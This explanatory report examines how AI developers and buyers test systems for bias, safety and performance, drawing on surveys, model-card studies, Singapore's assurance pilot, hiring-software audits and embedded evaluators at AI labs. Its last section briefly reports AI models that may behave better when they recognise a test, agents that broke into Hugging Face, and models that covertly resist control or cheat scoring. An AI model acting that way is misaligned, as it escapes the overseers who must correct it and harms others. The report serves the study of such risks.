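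Bias testing is about 20 percentage points less common than security testing. The reasoning about who bears the consequences predicts this gap, but the gap could also arise because bias is harder to measure, or because some features, such as one that writes spreadsheet formulas, leave little room for bias.

The percentages describe individual respondents and are weak evidence of how many products went untested. The board's approval is compulsory, yet only 55.9% reported safety evaluation, probably because many of the engineers leave that work to specialist colleagues. Similarly, the 39.7% figure for bias testing doesn't show that the other 60% of features went untested for bias. The study also found that 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in testing, which van der Maden and colleagues mistakenly quote as the share of effort that teams spend on it.

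One engineer described filters that stop a feature from producing racist, sexist or otherwise inappropriate comments. Such filters protect users from offence and Microsoft from embarrassment, but they wouldn't reveal that a CV tool selects women at seven-tenths of the rate for men, because a tool can discriminate without producing offensive language.

After release, privacy rules kept developers from reading customers' conversations with the product, so they relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, how often the system apologised, and whether users kept the text it wrote. Some teams also had a language model grade the conversations without showing them to staff. Ratings and kept text measure how satisfied the user is. A recruiter might be happy with a summary that treats an applicant unfairly, and the applicant has no way to rate it.

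### Tests that companies keep to themselves

A company can also test for harm without publishing anything. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with a method of scoring the answers. Four of the five worked in industry at the time of the interviews, between November 2025 and January 2026. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

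The participants from industry said their companies needed safety evaluations to make important decisions, but that published benchmarks played no part in those decisions. The companies used red teaming, records of what users had typed, and user feedback, and kept changing their methods as new problems appeared. One participant thought public safety scores mostly let a company say its product is fine, and that companies often publish them for public relations. Another feared the scores give developers a false sense of safety.

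They had practical reasons to distrust fixed tests. Once a developer publishes a set of questions, AI companies may include it in their training data, and later models can pass without being any safer. New harms also appear, such as bad advice about weight-loss drugs. Only one of the five had kept a benchmark up to date. Some of the others saw little reason to, because they didn't know whether anyone used their work.

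The interviews also show why testing for harm can take more work than testing for accuracy. The developer of the mental-health benchmark found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. The project needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling before the experts' judgements were consistent enough to use. Another participant saw such disagreement as useful information, because stereotypes differ between countries and a single correct answer would hide those differences. Whether the disagreement is resolved or kept, the test is less attractive to a company that wants a quick pass or fail.

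The study had five participants, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so it shows that private safety testing exists but not how common it is. Outsiders cannot check the quality of these internal evaluations because companies rarely share them.

### Who chose to answer

People who agree to discuss testing are probably more interested in it than their coworkers. Pan and colleagues recruited through events for agent developers and their own professional networks, and set out to study successful deployments. van der Maden and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, and acknowledge that they may have missed teams that had given up on formal evaluation. Fewer than 3% of the people who received the survey at Microsoft answered it. If engineers who care about safety were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the survey would greatly overstate how common safety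 testing is.

All four studies also rely on what people say about their own work. Respondents may want to appear competent and responsible, and most people know they ought to care about bias. An engineer might tick "bias and fairness evaluation" after trying a few prompts or after a month of careful measurement. Pan and colleagues say they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which would help to distinguish cursory testing from thorough testing.

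Both problems probably make testing for harm look more common than it is, but secrecy has the opposite effect. If a company keeps its bias tests under legal privilege, as Workday did, its engineers may not know about them or may not feel free to mention them to a researcher. Pan and colleagues note that company policies affected which teams accepted an interview. Nobody has measured these effects, so the percentages can't be corrected for them.

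A more basic limitation is that nearly all these people build AI products. An employer that buys a finished CV tool faces different costs and knows less about the system, so its practices could be quite different.

### What British buyers know and want

Research on the UK market for AI assurance provides more information about buyers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 30 interviews and an economic analysis. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports 94% familiarity with performance testing, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming. Risk assessments were the most familiar method, at 98%.

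These figures measure whether leaders know about a test, so they set only a rough upper limit on how many have commissioned one. If 38% of leaders are unfamiliar with bias audits, few of those leaders can have knowingly commissioned one, although their staff may have done so or may use another name for it. The 94% figure for performance testing is so high that it sets almost no limit.

The labels also overlap. An interviewee from the self-driving vehicle industry said that people there often talk about performance testing, specifically "safety performance testing". Avoiding collisions is a large part of a self-driving car's performance, so some of the 94% may have been thinking of tests for harm. In recruitment, where people often cite bias as a risk, business leaders were more familiar with the term "ethical AI".

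DSIT's economic analysis suggests that most organisations that use assurance do so to protect their reputation. Business leaders in the survey and interviews thought mainly of physical, economic and psychological harm, which can damage a company's name. This motive gives outsiders some protection, but only against harm that is likely to become public, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. The wrongful rejection of a job applicant rarely makes the news. Specialist assurance firms get much of their business from finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies are sensitive to risk and already used to outside checks.

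Of the 524 companies that DSIT counted in the AI assurance market, 225 were AI developers and 84 were assurance specialists. Developers know their systems best, but DSIT warns that they may accept more or less risk than users would, which could lead them to spend the wrong amount on testing.

Public bodies have further reasons to test. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with government representatives and industry suppliers, held between August and October 2025. Interviewees wanted systems that would give them an operational advantage, and they wanted to check vendors' claims. They also worried about errors that could kill people or cause miscarriages of justice, and they had to follow government policy on AI. They turned to outside testers because they were short of skills, staff and money, and because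 some were wary of vendors assessing the safety of their own products.

Before rolling out live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people, the police, as the buyer, paid for independent tests of its accuracy and bias, organised by the National Physical Laboratory. A police force answers to courts and the public for a wrongful stop, so an unfair system usually has more serious consequences for it than for a private employer.

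Even in this sector, some organisations value assurance less than the risks seem to warrant. Karner and colleagues found that some see it as a box-ticking exercise or an obstacle to innovation, and that others assume every system they buy has already undergone it. Buyers who assume this have no reason to order a test and may not ask the provider what it tested.

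## What published evaluations cover

A buyer who assumes that somebody has already tested a system can check what its developer has published. Developers usually release a large AI model with a *model card* or *system card*, which describes the model and gives its test results. Researchers can count what these documents contain without relying on interviews, but they see only what developers chose to publish.

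### Seven kinds of impact on a scale from 0 to 3

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published with a new model, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. All the documents concern *foundation models*, which are general-purpose models not yet built into a particular application. A CV-screening tool would not be in the sample, though the language model inside it might be.

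The researchers looked for seven kinds of impact, and many release reports contained no evaluation of them:

| Kind of impact | What it covers | Release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, culturally offensive material | 50% |
| Financial cost | The cost of training and running the model | 54% |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions | 59% |
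| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | 65% |
| Bias | Stereotypes and other harmful associations | 67% |
| Privacy | Memorising or leaking personal data | 83% |
| Data and moderation labour | Conditions of the people who label data and filter content | 92% |

Volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each report from 0 to 3 in every category. On bias, for example, a report that doesn't cover the subject scores 0, one that says only that the model may produce stereotypes scores 1, and one that gives the model's percentage on a named bias test scores 2. To score 3, the report must also explain the test well enough for readers to understand the result, for instance by describing the data and the method's limits. The standard is less demanding for environmental and financial costs, where naming the type of computer chip is enough for a 1. Pairs of volunteers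 independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

The scale measures how fully a document describes a test, so a weak test with a full description scores 3, and a rigorous test that the developer kept private scores 0.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The two averages are not quite comparable, because a developer's report scored 0 for every category it left out, while the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study with nothing on bias never entered the bias average. The only outside sources they accepted were peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, and peer reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method.

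The study's other figures allow a fairer comparison. Its quarterly averages for release reports work out at about 0.56 overall, so the 0.77 probably also includes the fuller reports that developers published later. About 67% of the scores behind that 0.56 are zeros. Without them, the average is:

0.56 ÷ 0.33 = 1.7

When developers covered a category at release, they typically wrote something between a vague mention and a bare result. A little over half of the difference between 0.56 and 2.64 comes from topics they left out, and the rest from giving less detail on the topics they covered.

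Scores also vary by developer. Google averaged 1.30 at release, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored 0 in every category for all three of its models.

These scores do not rank how carefully the companies test, because the seven categories exclude dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports that developers had produced with outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, but left them out because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. A developer could therefore test exhaustively whether its model helps people make biological weapons, publish all the results and still score 0.

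### The decline in reporting on bias and the environment

The quarterly figures also show how reporting changed. Combining them by year, and weighting each quarter by its number of models, gives these average scores for release reports:

| Year | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
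| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Some companies have reported less over time, so the fall in the average can't be due only to newcomers that report little joining the sample. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent one. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

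The fall is clearer in the environmental score than in the bias score. The bias score jumped back to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out that quarter. The environmental score stayed at 0.18.

To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, and the others came from non-profits, universities and a civil society group. One company employee said bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another said companies report nothing about the environment, "a touchy subject", because they don't want to look bad.

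The second remark is about publishing, while the first could be about testing, publishing or both. The interviewers also showed participants charts of the trends before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged participants to find reasons for a decline they hadn't noticed themselves.

### Why offensive content gets more attention than bias

Half of the release reports covered sensitive content, and a third covered bias. A university researcher told the interviewers that companies worry about their reputation and so concentrate on toxic language, which corporate risk management already covers. Bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation, since one screenshot can't expose an impact ratio of 0.70 the way it can expose a chatbot's racist insult.

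Interviewees also said that offensive content is easier to measure than the other categories. A company employee explained that it is simpler to define once the tester has chosen a cultural setting, and called the other categories "fairly nebulous". The university researcher said there are no evaluations for bias because it depends so much on context. The same study found hundreds of results from bias tests, so this is an exaggeration, but a general test may well reveal little about bias in a particular use.

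The third-party results suggest that ease of measurement strongly affects what gets evaluated. Outsiders don't have a developer's reputation to protect, yet 51% of their results concerned sensitive content and only 17% concerned bias. Part of this difference may come from the search, which used broader terms for sensitive content, including "harm" and "culture".

One company employee said more generally that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This fits the earlier arithmetic for the CV tool. The remark is one person's description, but it is about which tests are run at all, which most of the evidence from published documents cannot show.

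Outsiders can fill some gaps in developers' reporting by questioning a model and measuring its stereotypes, but they cannot find out how much electricity a company used or what it paid the people who labelled its data. Only 8% of release reports included any information on data and moderation labour, and researchers found no third-party results on it.

### What research papers measure

Research papers are another source of published evaluations. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 academic and industry papers on AI agents from January 2023 to April 2025. They recorded whether each paper used at least one measure of each of these kinds:

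- 83% used technical measures, such as task success, accuracy or speed.
- 53% used measures of safety and governance, such as robustness, compliance or explainability.
- 30% used human-centred measures, such as trust or ease of use.
- 30% used economic measures, such as cost savings or return on investment.

More of the reviewed papers examined safety than examined whether an agent saved money, even though higher productivity is the most common reason teams give for deploying agents. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues conclude that the industry's productivity claims are premature because so few evaluations look beyond technical scores.

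The 53% is generous, however, because a paper with a single robustness check counts the same as one devoted to preventing harm, and robustness is often a matter of performance. None of the four groups includes fairness among its examples. The human-centred measures concern the people who use an agent, so they would include a recruiter's trust in a CV tool but not the tool's effect on applicants.

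The review also reports economic measures in 39% of industry papers and 14% of academic papers, and human-centred measures in 57% and 34%, respectively. This breakdown is unreliable, because both human-centred figures are higher than the 30% reported for all 84 papers, which is impossible if every paper belongs to one of the two groups. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent industry practice, because companies keep many of their evaluation methods private.

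*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025, and 1,178 of them concern safety and reliability. These make up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

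The two groups differed more in the topics they chose. Companies concentrated on testing models before release and on *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas the researchers considered high-stakes, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These shares may be too low, because the researchers searched titles and abstracts for a limited set of keywords. The medical terms they list are hospital, health insurance and clinician, so they could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients.

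The detailed counts, which adjust for shared authorship, fit the idea that companies study the harms that drive customers away. Overall, universities published more than twice as many papers as companies, but companies nearly matched them on accuracy problems, such as invented facts and coding errors, with 24 papers against 28. On misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't the developer's customers, companies published 8 papers and universities published 53.

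Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their sample, so their results show which subjects companies research. A company could still run routine bias tests on its products without writing papers about those tests.

### Which benchmarks developers report

When developers publish scores, they mostly choose the same performance benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares seven leading models on nine well-known capability benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics and coding, and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, which test matters such as bias, security and factual accuracy. It records whether each developer reported a score:

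| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability scores and 5 of the 63 others. The gap partly reflects how far developers agree on which tests to use. A developer that wrote its own bias test and published the results would still have a blank in this table. Stanford HAI notes that the companies do test internally, and that fairness is hard to put on a common scale because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Still, the lack of shared tests means that buyers often cannot compare two models on bias, though they can quickly compare them on mathematics.

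Even a long list of benchmark scores may reveal little about the most serious risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared six public benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which translates the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models into specific commitments. They had a language model sort all 194,955 questions by the abilities and tendencies that the Code lists, after checking its judgement against human experts on 597 questions. They then linked those abilities and tendencies to the Code's four main risks:

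| Risk | Share of questions related to it |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 0.8% |
| Loss of control over AI | 0.4% |

The first figure greatly overstates how well the benchmarks cover manipulation. It includes about 105,000 questions that could show a model inventing facts. Most of these are performance tests from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and are labeled as safety tests because any wrong answer counts as an invented fact. Another 56,000 questions concern bias, nearly all from one benchmark, BBQ. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

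The low figures for the other risks depend partly on the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues reviewed the documents of five major developers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but did not include it among the six benchmarks in their own study. The number of questions is also a poor measure of a test's strength. An evaluator could learn more about cyberattacks from ten realistic hacking exercises than from a thousand multiple-choice questions. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from outside specialists, which their count leaves out. Their study gives good reason to doubt that a regulator can learn much about safety from a high MMLU score, but it is much weaker evidence that developers ignore these risks.

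The same review found that all five developers reported results on MMLU, a performance benchmark, but only OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on BBQ, which tests for social bias.

Less prominent models show a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of 100 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found evaluation scores in more than 90% of the cards. Many cards mentioned safety and bias, but few described them in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found that safety sections often rely on general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone tested for it.

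Developers give too little detail about their performance tests, as they do about their tests for harm. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks of many kinds. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers could rarely check a score against a second source. Developers are still much more likely to publish scores from performance tests than from tests for harm.

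### Tests that developers run and don't publish

The main objection to all these counts is that developers may run tests without publishing the results. In a hypothetical case, 100 developers each test a model for accuracy and for bias. Ninety publish the accuracy score, because a good score attracts customers. Thirty publish the bias score, and the rest keep it private because it might embarrass them or help someone sue. A researcher who counts documents would find accuracy results from 90% of developers and bias results from 30%, even though all of them ran both tests.

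Some developers test their models without publishing the results at once. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results for it about a year and a half later. The practitioners' accounts of private safety tests and Workday's use of legal privilege for its bias data also suggest that some testing goes unpublished. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looked at public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Among those with a model or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Several widely used generators, including Midjourney, had no card. The paper warns against concluding that the other companies lack safeguards.

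Growing secrecy could also explain part of the decline in reporting on bias. Stanford HAI cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models, such as training data and computing power. The average score rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. A company that has become more secretive about everything will publish less about bias even if it tests for it as much as before.

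But secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole gap between published testing for performance and for harm. The employee who listed product adoption, business metrics and regulation gave them as reasons for running evaluations, so tests that serve none of them may not be run at all. Other interviewees said that most social impacts lack good evaluation methods and that organisations are short of staff to do the work, which would limit private testing as well. The interviewers also had an optional question about whether developers had run evaluations that they left out of their reports, but the study gives no tally of the answers, which would have been the most direct evidence on this point.

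Published evaluations are therefore a poor guide to how much testing takes place, and they probably exaggerate the difference between performance testing and safety and ethics testing. Only people with access, such as the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI labs, can find out what testing developers do in private.

Whether a developer ran no bias tests or ran them without publishing the results matters less to an employer choosing a model for its CV tool. The employer can't compare two developers' unpublished results, or distinguish a developer that tested and found no bias from one that never tested. A private test may still have led the developer to fix a problem, which would benefit applicants.

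## What clients asked outside testers to do

Records of commissioned tests show which questions a company chose when it had an outside tester available. They therefore reveal, at least in part, what else the client could have asked for, which a published score does not. Companies rarely release such records, but a government-run project in Singapore produced a set of 17.

### Seventeen commissions in Singapore

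In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 12 of the applications served people inside an organisation and five served customers or the public. All but one were already in use, some with a limited group of users.

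Each deployer first named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers examined some of these in March and April. Deployers worried most about output that was inaccurate, incomplete or unstable. Their next concern was breaches of existing laws and company rules, since many worked in regulated industries. They also worried about harmful content, particularly in applications for the public.

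The AI Verify Foundation gives no counts behind this ranking, but its main report identifies a risk or a test for 12 of the 17 applications:

| Deployer | Application | What the deployer feared or the tester looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or wrong follow-up advice for a patient |
| Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Missing or wrong names, dates, amounts and instructions |
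| Unique | Investment research assistant | Inaccurate or irrelevant search results |
| NCS | Coding assistant | Poor or insecure code |
| Standard Chartered | Emails to wealth-management clients | Breaches of rules on investment advice |
| Changi Airport | Virtual concierge | Needless refusals |
| CheckMate | Scam and fact checker | Attackers who disable it or make it pass a scam as genuine |
| A high-tech manufacturer | Internal knowledge chatbot | Leaks of confidential intellectual property |
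| Fourtitude | Customer-service chatbot in Malaysia | Offence to religious, cultural or racial sensitivities |
| Synapxe | Public health assistant | Content that endangers a user's wellbeing |
| ultra mAInds | Company search platform | Harmful content |
| MIND Interview | Candidate screening | Unfair bias |

Six of the 12 deployers were mainly concerned with output quality, if Standard Chartered is counted under accuracy, which its listed measures covered. Three were mainly concerned with harmful content, two with security and one with fairness. The other five applications include an internal chatbot at the bank UOB and a chatbot on road safety. Even if all five of their deployers had chosen fairness, which is unlikely, the total for fairness would have been six of 17.

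MIND Interview's tool is the only one of the 12 meant mainly to help choose between people, so having only one fairness test is weaker evidence that clients neglected fairness than it seems.

Many of the accuracy tests also protected people outside the client organizations. If Changi General Hospital's application gave the wrong follow-up advice, a patient who should return for a scan in six months might not be called back for two years. The testing firm SoftServe used historical data to look for such errors. Tookitaki's assistant helps investigate suspicious payments, and a wrong name in its description of a case could cast suspicion on an innocent customer.

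### From the risk to the measure

Testers can measure the same risk in different ways. MIND Interview had the simplest task because an accepted measure of unequal selection already existed. Its tester, Fairly, calculated impact ratios by sex, race, and the two combined, the three breakdowns New York City requires.

The combined figure can expose a problem that the other two hide. Suppose a tool receives 100 applications from each of four groups and selects 40 white men, 20 white women, 20 Black men and 40 Black women. It has then selected 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, and 60 of 200 applicants of each race. The impact ratio is 1.00 by sex and 1.00 by race, but the combined ratio is:

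0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50

White women and Black men had half the chance of selection that the others had.

Standard Chartered's commission shows how a measure can drift away from the risk. The bank uses its application to draft emails from wealth managers to clients, and it worried about breaking regulations and internal rules on investment advice. The measures that the AI Verify Foundation lists for it cover something else. The accuracy measure was how often the drafts invented facts or contradicted their sources. The measure of stability was the *cosine similarity* of drafts that the application wrote from the same inputs. Software turns each draft into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares two lists, *a* and *b*, like this:

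similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Two drafts with almost the same content score close to 1 on stability. An application that recommended the same risky fund to a cautious client every time would therefore score very well, and it would also pass on accuracy if it described the fund correctly. The advice could still break the rules, which commonly require a bank to recommend suitable investments. Neither measure checks compliance, though PwC, the bank's tester, may have checked it in some other way.

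Synapxe and Changi Airport worried about opposite mistakes. Synapxe runs an assistant for the public on HealthHub, a health service, and feared that it would say something dangerous about mental health, alcohol or healthcare habits. Its tester scored how well the assistant blocked requests outside its policy. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its virtual concierge turned travellers away for no good reason:

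false refusal rate = refused requests it should have answered ÷ all refused requests

A deployer needs both Synapxe's measure and the airport's, because an assistant could score perfectly on the first by refusing every request and on the second by answering every one. The airport had its concierge tested both ways. One tester tried it on six kinds of harmful content, and another simulated large numbers of conversations to look for invented facts, toxic language and excessive refusals.

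The airport's measure is the share of refused requests that the concierge should have answered, so it can fall even when wrongful refusals increase. Suppose travellers ask 10,000 questions and the concierge refuses 100, including 20 that it should have answered. The rate is 20%. After someone tightens the filter, the concierge refuses 1,000, including 150 that it should have answered. The rate falls to 15%, although the concierge has wrongly refused more than seven times as many questions.

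Testers used language models to mark the results in 14 of the 17 cases. Human reviewers took part in 13, often to check the models' marks. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except in tests for harmful content, because no public set of questions covers a particular hospital's reports or a particular bank's emails.

### How the pilot differed from an ordinary purchase

The pilot required each deployer to use an outside tester and to submit an application that was live or that it intended to launch. The tester had to examine the application itself, not only the underlying model. The organisers excluded reviews of whether a company had followed the right procedures, and in some cases they matched deployer and tester themselves. Without these restrictions, a client acting alone could keep the work in-house, pay for a review of its procedures, or choose a tester with a reputation for leniency.

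Publicity probably affected who took part. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* records that the organisers released the results and 17 case studies at a technology conference on 29 May 2025. Three deployers withheld their names, and the pharmaceutical company MSD kept its application secret. But for a company that feared an embarrassing result, staying away was easier. Ordinary clients are therefore probably less interested in testing for harm than these volunteers were.

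The organisers' own interests, however, favoured reliability. In its introduction to the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation calls for a shift from the safety of models to the reliability of whole applications, and says that wider adoption of generative AI depends on it. Deployers who joined on those terms would naturally think of accuracy first. The pilot is therefore good evidence of what companies choose to test when asked to make an application dependable, but weaker evidence of what they would choose if asked whom it might hurt.

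The pilot led to draft voluntary guidelines, the Starter Kit, which the authority put out for consultation. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks it covered at that stage: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. The draft did not cover unfair bias, so an employer could have followed all of it when testing its CV tool without calculating an impact ratio. The first members of a second cohort had also signed up.

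Participants asked for common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system, and for a scheme to accredit testing firms. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro, one of the firms in the pilot, was among those who supported accreditation. Accreditation would benefit established testers, but it would also help clients that cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

### Two audits of hiring software

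Some companies have paid for fairness tests outside any government project. Two American sellers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, did so at about the same time, and both publicised the results.

HireVue's software scores the answers that job applicants give in recorded video interviews. Campaigners had attacked the company for analysing applicants' faces. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. ORCAA asked groups with a stake in these assessments what could go wrong, and looked at how HireVue dealt with their concerns. This approach can reveal problems that statistics would not, such as software that handles an applicant's accent poorly. But the audit did not cover the facial analysis or the assessments that HireVue tailored to particular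 employers.

In a January 2021 press release, HireVue presented ORCAA's audit as confirmation that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. It also announced that it had dropped facial analysis. Readers had to accept restrictions on the use of the full report before they could download it. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, read the report and objected that an audit of one narrow use could not support a claim about HireVue's assessments in general. His objection concerns the press release more than the audit, since ORCAA could answer its questions well and still have no control over how HireVue described the answers.

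pymetrics asked for something more technical. Applicants play short computer games, and the company trains a model for each employer on the results of that employer's successful staff. Before an employer uses the model, pymetrics adjusts it until it satisfies the four-fifths rule. The company paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to find out whether this safeguard worked. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe the result in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

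The researchers and the company agreed on the questions in advance. The main one was whether the software applied the four-fifths rule correctly. The researchers also examined whether the models used applicants' race or sex to make predictions, whether anyone could bypass the safeguard by mistake or on purpose, and what human checks were in place. They had access to the source code, which is far more than black-box access. They concluded that the safeguard worked.

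The outside experts who inspected pymetrics's code did not test whether its games predict how well anyone does a job. They also took the four-fifths rule as the standard without asking whether it was a good one. The company could truthfully say that the experts had found that it kept its promise on fairness, but not that they had found the games relevant to the work.

The Northeastern team published its method and findings in an academic paper, so readers could see the audit's limits. Several pymetrics employees were co-authors, which helped the researchers describe the system accurately but made the paper look less independent.

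Both companies bought a kind of test that few clients are likely to buy, judging by the arithmetic for the CV tool. Their reason was unusual. They sold to employers that could face discrimination claims, so a favourable audit also helped with sales. That reason would not lead a company to pay testers to ask questions whose answers might put customers off.

### Outside evaluators inside AI labs

The companies that build the most advanced models also commission outside tests, mostly for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it coordinated outside assessments of subjects including deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work. The teams used their own methods.

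Such tests often came late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this matters. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by questioning the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught problems such as those behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it hoped to do embedded evaluation itself, though that doesn't make its reasons weaker.

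In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their organisations with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement in October, with a team from the non-profit evaluator METR. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic told its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on such risks.

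Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve anything they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information. Only METR has reached the top tier, which combines those publication rights with employee-like access.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly resist control. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, and its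 findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give enough detail for a comparison with METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Four questions about models that subvert control | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
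| Time | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk staff, except for customer data, privileged legal material and model design | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models |

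Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept that promise, but credits it for choosing capable evaluators when nobody forced it to choose any.

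By early December, Apollo was complaining in public. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, is quoted as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo wanted to answer broad questions, including whether training encourages models to subvert control. It cannot answer that for OpenAI's models as a group if it sees only part of one model's training.

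These commissions are evidence that clients consider more than performance. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders look for behaviour that could hurt people who never used their products. But a model that escapes control would also be a disaster for its developer, which would bear far more of the harm than an employer does when its CV tool treats applicants unfairly. None of the assignments in the table covers bias, so an employer could not learn from the resulting reports whether a model is fair to women.

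### Evaluators who take no fee

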